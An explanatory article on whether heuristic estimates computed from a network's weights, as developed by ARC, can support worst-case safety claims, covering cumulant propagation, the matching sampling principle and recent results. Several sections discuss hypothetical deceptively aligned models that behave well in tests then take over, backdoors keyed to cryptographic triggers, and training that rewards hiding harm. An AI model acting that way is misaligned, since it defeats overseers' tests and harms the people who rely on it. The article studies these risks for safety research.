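# Can heuristic estimates support worst-case safety claims against adversarially trained models?

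## What a heuristic estimate is and why safety claims might use one

A heuristic estimate of a neural network's behavior is a number calculated from the network's weights, which are the values that training adjusts, rather than from test results. The weights and the network's design determine everything it computes, so they also determine how often it will do something harmful, including things it has never done in a test. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network, so a heuristic estimate relies on the default assumption that two quantities inside the network are independent until someone points out a connection between them.

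The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, has developed the idea of heuristic estimates since 2022, mainly for failures too rare to turn up in tests. However, these estimates carry no guarantee. That is a bigger problem if a person or a training process has shaped the network to cause harm through exactly the connections nobody pointed out.

### The probability in question

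Take an AI engineering assistant, the example in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). Call the model M. It takes a project description x and returns a suggested action, M(x). A second program, the catastrophe detector C, examines the action and outputs 1 if it would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it would not. The project descriptions come from some distribution D, which fixes how likely each input is. The quantity wanted is then

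P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D,

or in words, how likely the assistant is to suggest something that C flags when the input comes from D. The bar for "catastrophe" is high. It means behavior that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is bad but does not count.

ARC assumes that running C on every suggestion before anyone acts on it would take too much computation. A careful detector might be a team of language models that investigates each action at length, and it could take far longer to run than M does. Blocking an output can also be dangerous if the situation is urgent and there is no safe fallback.

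The probability leaves out any kind of harm that C cannot recognize, and a model more capable than its detector might well find harms of that kind. It also leaves out inputs that D never produces.

### Why tests are not enough

The usual way to measure a failure rate is to draw inputs from D, run the model and count the failures. Hilton (2025) notes in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, that a test of a billion runs may easily miss a failure rarer than one in a billion. But people query models billions of times a day, so even rare worst-case behaviors will occur, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Suppose a failure has a one in ten billion chance of occurring on each query, and the model gets five billion queries a day. The failure will happen once every two days on average, but a test of a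 billion runs would miss it about nine times in ten.

Mark Xu, then a researcher at ARC, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 that if a million samples produce no harm, the rate of harm cannot be much above one in a million. But this holds only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. Filan gave the example of a system that checks the date each morning and plans to behave well on days 1, 2 and 3, then take over on day 50. Xu supposed that training covers the first 40 days and deployment runs to day 60, in which case every test during training comes back clean. Hilton describes a similar model that behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032.

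A red team, meaning people who deliberately search for inputs that cause bad behavior, can do better than random sampling, but it still has to construct an input that triggers the behavior. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not make a capable model act as if it were 2032, because other details won't fit. Cryptographic triggers are even harder to construct. A hash function is quick to compute but very hard to invert, so a model could behave badly only on an input with a particular hash that no red team can construct.

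A good estimator would make the red team's job easier. The red team could randomize the president's name and any other details it cannot fake, describing a distribution in which some input would convince the model. The estimator would then have to calculate the total probability of such inputs, without anyone needing to find one. Hilton imagines it identifying three neurons that each check one detail, and working out from the weights that harm follows if all three fire together.

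The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that heuristic estimates can support worst-case safety claims, but it is some distance from that goal. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a May 2026 paper partly funded by the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, presents a method that beats sampling on simple layered networks whose weights are still random. ARC's accompanying post, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), says that extending the method to trained networks is essential for practical use and much harder.

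### Multiplying when nobody knows better

The default assumption is older than neural networks, and number theory illustrates it best. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) borrow their main example from the mathematician Terence Tao. The problem is to estimate how many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 17 and 19, lie below some large number N.

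A random whole number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so does the number two above it. The chance that both are prime is extremely hard to calculate, but it can be estimated using the presumption of independence, which means multiplying the chances of two events when there is no information about how they are related. (For quantities in general, the default guess is that the mean of XY equals the mean of X times the mean of Y.) Each pair then has about a 1/ln² N chance of being twin primes, which gives about N/ln² N such pairs below N. That total grows without limit as N increases, and treating the pairs as independent of one another gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes.

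This last statement is the twin prime conjecture. Mathematicians still had no proof of it in September 2026, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026). The best result at that point, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was that some gap of at most 186 between primes occurs infinitely often.

The same argument gives the wrong answer for pairs (x, x+1). Each number is prime with a chance of about 1/ln N, so the argument again predicts about N/ln² N such pairs, and infinitely many of them with probability 1. In fact there is exactly one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. The estimate fails because it treats the two numbers' chances of being prime as independent.

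Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways a heuristic estimate can miss. The first is chance. The estimate for twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100 is about one pair, but finding none or several would not be surprising. (There are four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009.) The second, which they call defeasibility, is that the estimate may overlook a connection between the events and change once somebody notices it. The known connections raise the twin prime estimate by only about 30%. If x is an odd prime, then x+2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, but corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on cancel part of that gain. For neighbors x and x+1, the estimate drops to zero above 2, because one of the two numbers is always even.

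The probability that comes with a heuristic estimate covers only chance. The probability of 1 for neighboring primes was wrong because it made no allowance for a connection that nobody had noticed. An estimate of harm can be wrong for the same reason, even if its margin of error is small, because that margin assumes the list of known connections is complete.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to write a program, called a heuristic estimator, that carries out this style of reasoning. A proof checker takes a claim and a proposed proof and returns true, false or no verdict. A heuristic estimator takes the definition of a quantity, plus any arguments people supply, and always returns a best guess. Without arguments, it uses the default. "One of the two is always even" is one such argument. In later writing, ARC calls these arguments explanations or advice.

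New arguments can revise the estimate, but they can also make it worse. Someone who learns only that x+2 must be odd will double the naive twin prime estimate, moving it further from the corrected value. Christiano and colleagues accept this as unavoidable. They also list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, such as that its estimates add up the way averages do, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all six.

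The same mistake can happen with neural networks. In an example the Alignment Research Center credits to Thomas Read, the first layer of a tiny network computes a complicated yes-or-no function h of the input, then passes on both the answer and the input. The second layer computes h again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. But an estimator that works one layer at a time and cannot analyze h will treat the answers as two independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of outputting 1, when the true chance is 100%. Pointing out that both layers compute the same function corrects the estimate.

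### Three conditions at one in a million

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) applies the presumption to a catastrophe. Suppose that someone studies the internals of C and finds that it outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold for the model's output. Each holds for one input in a million, and the structure of M and D gives reason to treat them as independent. The estimate is then

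10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Getting that figure by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, which is too many to be practical. The heuristic estimate needs only the three separate rates, which take about a million runs each to measure, or 3 million in total. It might need fewer if the conditions themselves have structure it can exploit. ARC presents the example as a simplification and does not expect real networks to separate neatly into three conditions, or a person to be able to read their structure. The explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, and a program would use it.

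The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent, and it could be far too low if they are not. Suppose each condition still has a rate of one in a million, but the other two both hold in one in a thousand of the cases where the first does. All three would then coincide with probability 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. A model that answers a billion queries a day would have about one catastrophe every day, rather than one in about 2.7 million years. The 3 million runs would almost certainly not reveal this, because the first condition would hold in only about three of them, and it takes about a thousand such cases for the coincidence to appear once.

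The more probabilities an estimate multiplies, the more it depends on the assumption of independence. ARC's earlier post considers a detector that flags an action only if it is "too large" in 20 directions at once. Each direction has a one-in-a-hundred chance, so multiplying them gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible test could confirm a probability that small, so the case for it rests entirely on the reasons for multiplying.

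### Two meanings of "adversarially trained"

In machine learning, "adversarial training" usually refers to a defense. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe it as finding an input on which the model does badly, then training on that input. ARC's more general scheme searches over distributions. One process adjusts the distribution D to make C output 1 as often as possible, while another adjusts the model M to make C output 1 as rarely as possible. With good estimates, this training could continue after failures become too rare to find, because it could lower their estimated probability directly.

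From here on, an adversarially trained network is one that a person or process has shaped to hide harm from tests, which is close to the opposite of the defensive practice. The defensive practice can produce such a network by accident, because training against C rewards harmful outputs that C does not flag as much as harmless ones.

The adversary may be a person who plants a backdoor by altering the weights or adding examples to the training data, so that the network misbehaves on a trigger only that person knows. Hilton grants that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a network contains a backdoor, and that an estimator might need someone to point it out. The person best placed to do so is the adversary, who is unlikely to help.

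Training can also act as an adversary without anyone intending harm. If it rewards good test results, and some versions of the network get those results by concealing what they do elsewhere, training will favor those versions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher's overview of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, distinguishes the model from the data. It argues that sampling is good enough for learning what people ask a chatbot, since nothing has optimized those questions to mislead anyone. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the model's weights, because training has heavily optimized them to look good to people and "quite possibly to fool us". The presumption's success with prime numbers is likewise weak evidence about such a network, because no process selected the primes to make it fail.

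The third possibility is a model that aims to pass tests, as the one waiting for 2032 does. ARC calls a system deceptively aligned if it is malign and pretends to be benign, and its 2024 post argued that estimates suit this case rather well. However good the model is at telling tests from real use, it will probably mistake a test for real use now and then. It is therefore more likely than a harmless model to cause a catastrophe on test inputs, since complicated catastrophic plans do not come about by accident. Even an inaccurate estimate would be enough if it reflected that the model acts this way on purpose under some conditions.

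The argument is reasonable, but it has gaps, which the Alignment Research Center itself lists. The model might cause only harms that C cannot detect. Or it might cause harm only on a particular input that the testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve one day. If D leaves out that input, even a correct estimate over D will be low.

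## Stating the claim: average case, worst case and who chose the weights

A claim such as "the harm rate is below one in a trillion, even in the worst case" is ambiguous. The worst case could be the most harmful input anyone could type, the most misleading weights anyone could have trained, or the most misleading explanation anyone could give the estimator. Protecting against one of these doesn't protect against the others, so whoever makes the claim has to state which ones it covers.

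### What can vary

The harm rate P(C(M(x)) = 1) is an average over inputs, and a stronger claim covers every input. The estimator may also be accurate only for typical weights or for all weights. Combining these options gives four possible claims.

| Who chose the weights | Average over the input distribution D | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Most networks with random weights do harm about as often as estimated. | For most networks with random weights, the estimate correctly shows whether any harmful input exists. |
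| A stated training procedure | Most runs of the procedure produce a network that does harm about as often as estimated. | For most runs, the estimate correctly shows whether any harmful input exists. |
| An adversary | Whatever the weights, the network does harm about as often as estimated. | Whatever the weights, the estimate correctly shows whether any harmful input exists. |

Each of these also depends on which explanation, if any, the estimator is given. The estimator might be accurate with no explanation. It might be accurate given the best explanation that exists, which perhaps nobody can find, or given one that a known procedure can produce. The most demanding version requires accuracy given any explanation, including a deliberately deceptive one.

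A lab that worries about accidents in its own training might settle for the middle row. Someone judging a network from a developer they don't trust needs the bottom row, and an explanation that didn't come from that developer.

### From the average input to every input

Suppose an input is a string of n bits and D gives each of the 2ⁿ strings probability 2⁻ⁿ. If even one string causes harm, the harm rate is at least 2⁻ⁿ. A claim that the average harm rate is below 2⁻ⁿ is therefore also a claim that no input causes harm.

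To rule out every harmful input among 100-bit inputs, the estimate plus its possible error must be less than about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The figure of 10⁻¹⁸ from the example with three conditions would allow about 1.3 trillion harmful inputs. For a prompt of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, the total would have to be below roughly 10⁻²⁴⁰⁸.

Real inputs are not equally likely, so a worst-case claim requires the failure probability under the input distribution D to be lower than the probability of the rarest input that D can produce. However small the failure probability is, the claim doesn't cover inputs that D never produces.

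In an intermediate case, deployment differs from D by a limited amount. If no input becomes more than K times as likely as it was under D, the harm rate can rise at most K-fold. For K = 1,000, a rate of 10⁻¹² would rise to at most 10⁻⁹. But an attacker who can type anything may send the same string every time. If D is uniform over n-bit inputs, K is then 2ⁿ, and the claim again needs full precision.

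### The factors of RSA-2048

Some triggers are so unlikely under D that even a perfect estimate is no use. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when it encounters the factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number, the product of two large primes that nobody is publicly known to have found. A model could check a proposed pair of factors with a single multiplication.

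Suppose the testers suspect something like this and choose D so that every prompt contains a random 1,024-bit number. If both factors are that long, the probability that a prompt contains one of them is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. A perfect estimator would return a harm rate of about that size, and the model would pass any threshold a regulator might set. Training the model to lower the estimate would hardly help, because the estimate is already almost zero. But once somebody publishes the factors, anyone can trigger the harm by pasting one into a prompt.

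In late 2026 that day still looks distant, although factoring records fell quickly during the year. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which Weis found on September 19 with Anthropic's model Claude. It was the second record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The earlier number, RSA-260, has 862 bits. *New RSA number factored* puts the difficulty of breaking a key of that size at 74 bits, against 107 for a 2,048-bit key. Each bit of difficulty doubles the work, so the 2,048-bit key is about nine billion times harder to break.

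The RSA-896 computation took about 10 days and thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. On December 1, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimated that RSA-2048 would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as much work, which comes to about a billion years on the same chips. Rumors in late November that an AI lab had already broken RSA-2048 were false. The Anthropic paper at the center of the rumors was not about RSA, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). A Google system may also have improved the proven limit on factoring time that month, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), but the result is not a practical attack.

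A model triggered by the factors of RSA-896 would have passed every test in August 2026, and a perfect estimator would have given a negligible harm rate. Those factors have been on a public web page since September 19, so people could now send the trigger, even though the model's weights and the estimator's accuracy would be unchanged.

The Alignment Research Center wants D to be flexible enough to include distributions that nobody can sample from. For example, D could consist of prompts containing two numbers that multiply to RSA-2048, which takes one line to define even though nobody can write down an example. An estimator that works from the weights might not need one, because it could work out what the model does once its multiplication check succeeds. This is a requirement for a future method, well beyond estimators that handle random noise as input, and something would still have to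 direct the search toward RSA-2048 rather than some other puzzle.

### Correlations in the world

An estimate can also be wrong about ordinary inputs. Suppose an explanation shows that a model does harm only when a message is hostile, false and about medicine, and each of these is true of one message in a thousand. Treating the traits as independent gives an estimate of one in a billion. But hostile messages may be false more often than friendly ones. If the three traits always occurred together, the rate would be one in a thousand, a million times the estimate. The correlation comes from how people write, so inspecting the weights won't reveal it unless the model has learned it.

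The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that the estimator needs only the information the model has learned. If the model has learned that the traits go together, its weights encode the correlation, and a good explanation should include it. If the model hasn't learned this, it can't be relying on the correlation to cause harm. ARC's 2026 overview describes a similar aim for facts in general, which is that the explanation should incorporate whatever the model learns. If it did, even a plan based on science unknown to humans would raise the estimate.

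This answer is reasonable for deliberate harm, because a model waiting for an opportunity presumably has some expectation of how often one will come. It is weaker for accidents. If an unlucky mix of traits causes a model to behave harmfully, the model may have no estimate of how common that mix is, so an estimator limited to the model's information could be wrong by a factor of a million. Someone who quotes a harm rate for real users needs the true rate. It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to "know" a probability that it never uses.

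Another option is to sample the inputs and analyze only the model from its weights. ARC accepts sampling when the inputs are ordinary questions from users. In ARC's simplest example, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown mean. The estimator estimates the mean from samples, then uses the weights to calculate the model's average output over that curve. With T samples, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Running the model on every sample gives the same rate, but a larger error for the same number of samples. ARC has spent little time on harder cases.

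A developer could count how often the three traits occur together in logged messages without running the model or the detector on the messages. Measuring a one-in-a-billion coincidence would still take billions of messages.

The theory assumes uniformly random bits as input. To cover more structured inputs, such as pictures of animals, ARC suggests putting a generative model in front of the network to produce them from random bits, and treating the two models as one network. Any errors in the generator's correlations then carry over to the estimate.

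Sampling real inputs is safe only if nobody has shaped them to mislead. ARC makes an exception for data poisoning, where someone plants misleading examples in the data. People who try to break chatbots are surely another exception, because once they learned of the three traits, they would combine them on purpose.

### From random weights to chosen weights

Averages over weights can also hide errors. Suppose an estimator's mean squared error over random weights is d², so its typical error is d. If all of the error falls on a set of weights with probability q, the mean squared error on that set is d²/q and the typical error is d/√q.

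For q = 10⁻⁹, that is about 32,000 times d. An estimator with a typical error of one in a million (d = 10⁻⁶) could then return nearly zero for a network that does harm on 3% of inputs. To keep the typical error on such a set to 10⁻⁹, d would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Someone who tries a billion random settings of the weights can expect to land about once in a set with probability one in a billion, and could keep that setting because the estimator is wrong about it. Training is far more selective. If d is one in a million, the permitted error reaches 1 when q falls to 10⁻¹², which is no restriction, because an estimate of a probability can't be off by more than 1. Forty yes-or-no choices about the weights are enough to single out a set that small, and a large network has billions of weights. So even very good accuracy on random weights doesn't carry over to weights an adversary chose.

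An average over training runs is less fragile. If one run in a thousand goes wrong, the typical error among those runs is at most about 32 times d. The same factor applies if a developer trains 1,000 models and releases the one with the lowest estimate. But the average covers only runs of the stated procedure, so it no longer applies if somebody secretly adds poisoned examples to the data.

### The matching sampling principle

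The Alignment Research Center has turned its aims for estimators into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that an estimator can always do at least as well by reasoning from a network's structure as by running the network on random inputs for the same length of time.

Write M_θ(x) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. Here M_θ includes the catastrophe detector, so its average output is the harm rate. A tolerance ε sets how accurate the estimate has to be, and corresponds to 1/ε² random runs. The estimator must meet two numerical conditions:

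running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × (time for one run of M_θ)

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of M_θ's output).

The right-hand side of the second condition is the squared error expected from 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, the budget is about 10,000 runs. If the harm rate is 1%, the variance is about 0.0099 and the error can be at most about 0.1 percentage points.

Sampling alone would meet these conditions, at least on average, so the estimate must also be mechanistic. Suppose the default reasoning gives an average output of zero, and the estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a fully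 precise conjecture.

An estimator that only matched sampling would not be enough for catastrophes, because an estimate of zero satisfies the error condition whenever the true harm rate is below about ε², which is one divided by the number of runs. Observing no harm in that many runs would support much the same conclusion. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on all weights will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit, but no version of the principle guarantees this.

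#### Random weights

The average-case version draws the weights at random and averages the squared error over them. The estimator gets no explanation. ARC has a working method for this version on wide layered networks. But as just described, an adversary's weights can fall in a set so rare that errors there barely affect the average.

#### Every setting of the weights

ARC's mainline statement covers all weights θ, including the worst an adversary could choose. For every θ, there must be an explanation that makes the estimator match sampling, and it can be at most a constant times as long as θ.

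This simple version of the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to estimate the average output over x for a random c, and the explanation cannot depend on c. If c has 100 bits, it has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many for an explanation to list the average for each.

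The reason to think this could work for any weights is that large surprises ought to have causes. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 on half its inputs by default reasoning, but actually does so on 49%. About 10,000 samples would show the difference. One possible cause is that several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can include. Or perhaps only 10 of the bits matter, and by luck 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation can then list those 10 bits, and the estimator can try the combinations. If it has time for only 512, it counts the rest as 50/50 and still does slightly better than sampling.

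Even this version limits the estimator's error only on average over contexts. ARC doesn't require accuracy in every context because c might be a program for the network to run, and no explanation written beforehand could cover every program. Suppose a network does harm on 1% of inputs in ordinary contexts and ε is 0.01. The error condition then allows an average squared error of about 10⁻⁶, so the estimator could be completely wrong about one context in a million, and an adversary would want to hide a trigger in such a context.

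#### Training runs with an explanation built alongside

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so the "train and explain" version requires a procedure for finding one. For every training procedure T, which turns a random seed into weights, there must be an explaining procedure E that takes the same seed and produces an explanation in at most a constant multiple of T's computing time. The error condition holds on average over seeds and contexts. If explaining took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

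With unlimited computing power, T could find the worst possible weights and E could find the most helpful explanation, and this version would become the mainline one. With realistic limits, its claim is weaker but would still be usable.

| Version | Weights covered | Explanation | Error averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Typical random settings | None | Weights |
| Every setting | All, including an adversary's | The best that exists, findable or not | Contexts |
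| Train and explain | Typical results of a given training procedure | Built alongside training at similar cost | Training runs and contexts |

"Every T" includes a malicious developer's training procedure, but E has to follow the training that took place. An evaluator who receives only the finished weights must fall back on the mainline version, which offers no method for finding the explanation, and a practical method may not exist. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals only what it outputs for each input. The Alignment Research Center accepts that if someone could scramble a network's weights this way, standard mechanistic analysis of them would be hopeless in the worst case.

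#### Who wrote the explanation

None of the versions requires the estimator to check that the explanation is true. ARC defends this with the example of a training procedure that tries many random weights and keeps a set whose average output is unusually high by chance. A procedure that tracked the search could report this, but it couldn't give a short proof, so the estimator has to accept the report without verifying it.

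Requiring proof would mean multiplying the estimator's allowed time by the length of θ. For weights a trillion bits long, that is a trillion times longer, and ARC doubts that this would be feasible. Trusting the explanation is reasonable if the evaluator runs E. If the developer supplies the explanation, the matching sampling principle does not protect against a false one, even in the version that covers every setting of the weights.

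#### How far the worst case has got

The Alignment Research Center's main idea for handling chosen weights is to explain the process that produced them, so that the estimator can treat them as a typical product of that process. A network with a planted backdoor is extremely rare among random networks, but it may be quite typical of networks that somebody built by planting that kind of backdoor. If the explanation describes the right process, q is no longer tiny. The center's 2026 overview calls this part of the agenda half-baked. It says there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand" and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

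The closest attempt that ARC has described combines average-case and worst-case guarantees for a two-layer network. The error is averaged over the random weights of the first layer, but the guarantee must hold for every possible setting of the second. ARC doesn't expect its method for random networks to work here, because that method leaves out complicated correlations, and an adversarial second layer can make those matter most. In 2025 ARC had a partial solution, but it was practical only if the first layer was vastly wider than the input.

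## Computing the estimate and checking its accuracy on ordinary networks

The matching sampling principle sets a standard for estimators but doesn't provide a way to build one. The Alignment Research Center's main method starts from a short statistical summary of the inputs and carries it through the network one operation at a time, without running the network on any actual input. Versions of the method differ in how much of the dependence between signals the summary keeps.

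### Three algorithms on one small circuit

Take a circuit with three input bits, each an independent coin flip, that computes

z = (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

The output is 1 only when all three bits are 1, so its true average is 1/8. The AND of two bits equals their product, so the circuit only multiplies. Here y₁ is x₁x₂, y₂ is x₂x₃, and E[X] is the mean of X.

Mean propagation keeps only the mean of each signal and multiplies means wherever the circuit multiplies signals. The inputs have mean 1/2, so the estimated means are 1/4 for y₁ and y₂ and 1/16 for z. The estimate for z is half the true value because y₁ and y₂ both depend on x₂, but multiplying their means treats them as independent.

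Covariance propagation also keeps the covariance of every pair of signals, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together. It handles a product with two rules:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Cov(XY, W) = E[X]Cov(Y, W) + E[Y]Cov(X, W).

A fair bit has variance 1/4, and a signal's variance is its covariance with itself, so the second rule gives Cov(y₁, x₂) = 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Cov(y₁, x₃) is 0. Applying the rule again to y₂ = x₂x₃ gives Cov(y₁, y₂) = 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. The estimated mean of z is then 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/8, which equals the true mean.

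The second rule leaves out a term for three-way dependence between X, Y and W. That term is zero at every step in computing the mean of z, but not for the variance of y₁. The rule gives a variance of 1/8, while the true value is 3/16. If a later part of the circuit multiplied y₁ by itself, covariance propagation would estimate the mean of the product as 1/16 + 1/8 = 3/16. The true mean is 1/4, because a bit times itself is the same bit.

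The missing 1/16 is the third-order cumulant of x₁, x₂ and y₁, which is the average product of the three signals' deviations from their means. Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K and sets all higher ones to zero. Mean propagation is the case K = 1 and covariance propagation is K = 2. With K = 3, the rule for the missing cumulant reduces here to Var(x₁) × Var(x₂) = 1/16, which raises the estimated variance of y₁ to the correct 3/16. Setting the higher cumulants to zero extends the presumption of independence to larger groups of signals.

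Dropping the higher orders can produce impossible answers. Suppose a bit b is 1 a tenth of the time. Then b² − b is always 0, and so is its square. An estimator that doesn't know that b is a bit has to multiply the square out:

E[(b² − b)²] = E[b⁴] − 2E[b³] + E[b²].

The exact value of E[b⁴] includes the fourth-order cumulant of b, which is 0.0414. An estimator with K = 3 replaces that cumulant with zero and returns −0.0414 for the average of a square. This kind of error first appears at third order. The covariance rule above avoids it because the variance it gives XY is the variance of E[X]Y + E[Y]X, which is never negative.

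The example violates one of the six properties that Christiano and colleagues want from an estimator. If a quantity can be proved never to be negative, some argument should keep its estimate from going below zero. A harm rate calculated by cumulant propagation could also be negative, and rounding it up to zero would not make it reliable.

### The cost of each order

The computation needed grows quickly at higher orders because the number of possible groups of signals grows so fast. The table below shows the computation for a layer of 256 neurons, measured as the equivalent number of runs of the network and ignoring constant factors.

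| Highest order K | Distinct cumulants of that order | Cost of the basic method | Cost of the factorized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1 run | – |
| 2 | 32,896 | 256 runs | – |
| 3 | 2,829,056 | 65,536 runs | 256 runs |
| 4 | 183,181,376 | 16,777,216 runs | 65,536 runs |

The factorized method, from the May 2026 paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, stores the largest table of cumulants in compressed form. This saves a factor of about n for a layer of n neurons, but the constant factors are large. In one test with K = 3 and four hidden layers, the method used as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs, rather than 256.

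### Wide networks with random weights

The networks in the May 2026 paper are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, then applies a simple function to every result. The experiments mostly use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights are drawn independently from one with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The estimator receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output. The researchers average over many random networks only when they score the errors.

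Cumulants pass through the multiplication by weights exactly, so all the approximation happens at the ReLU step. Suppose two neurons receive signals with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, and the signals follow a joint bell curve. After ReLU, their covariance is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + …

For two different neurons in a layer of 256, c is typically around 1/16, and the first term alone is within 2% of the total. But the same formula must also give each neuron's variance, where c = 1. In that case, the first term is 27% too low, regardless of the network's width.

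The paper deals with this by treating single neurons separately. At second order, for example, the method calculates their variances exactly under the bell-curve assumption and approximates only the covariances between different neurons. If K is odd, it also tracks one extra number that summarizes the next order up. When the researchers removed both adjustments, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

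#### What the paper proves

The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. As the width n grows, the factorized method reaches a given squared error in 1/n of the time that sampling needs, up to constant factors. This holds when the target squared error is on the order of 1/n² or smaller, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The theorem averages the error over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error on the worst network. The proof also doesn't cover ReLU, although the researchers expect to be able to extend it.

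#### What the paper measures

The experiments cover widths from 4 to 256 and depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers, with K from 1 to 4 and five random seeds for each setting. The reference values come from about 17 billion runs per network.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which runs the network on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

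These comparisons count arithmetic operations. But the new programs often take more time to run than sampling does, because the Alignment Research Center made no serious attempt to optimize them for real hardware.

Depth is the more serious limitation. The paper conjectures that the squared error is at most about (L/n)ᴷ times a constant, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error bound by 8 at third order and by 16 at fourth. The bound would still be small for very wide networks, but nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling on random networks that are very deep, or on narrow ones when the estimate has to be very precise.

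#### Other random problems

Another mechanistic method besides cumulant propagation also competes with sampling. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only if a random vector passes k tests, each of which checks whether the vector lies on the positive side of a random plane. Treating the tests as independent gives an alarm probability of 2⁻ᵏ, but the planes are not quite perpendicular, so the tests are slightly correlated. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described an algorithm that accounts for this by adding one test at a time. After each addition, it replaces the product of all the tests so far with the low-degree polynomial that best approximates it. At the end, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. ARC had no general solution for planes drawn from an uneven distribution or for planes chosen by training.

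*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to random logical formulas and the permanents of random matrices. None of these problems has learned or adversarially chosen parameters.

ARC also hoped to prove that mechanistic estimators can always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error from N samples is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always has errors with a finite sum, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. This condition is formally defined, unlike the word "mechanistic", so an AI system could search for estimators that satisfy it.

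On December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the general conjecture is very likely false. An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a closely related statement, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. The counterexample doesn't affect the weaker claim that mechanistic estimators can always match sampling, and ARC calls it a small setback for its agenda. But it removes one possible way to test an estimator without relying on ARC's judgment of what counts as mechanistic.

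### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In June 2026 ARC opened the problem to the public. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) wrote that their methods break down as depth grows and that they were very confident others could improve them. They also strongly expected the best possible algorithms to use no sampling, although the rules allowed any method.

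AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the contest, gives each program the weights of random ReLU networks. The program has to return the average output of every neuron, but only the last layer counts toward the score, which is

(mean squared error) × max(0.5, fraction of the compute budget used).

Lower scores are better. A plain sampler scores about the same whether it uses half the budget or all of it, because halving the samples doubles the error. The final ranking uses networks that no contestant has seen, so a program can't win by memorizing answers.

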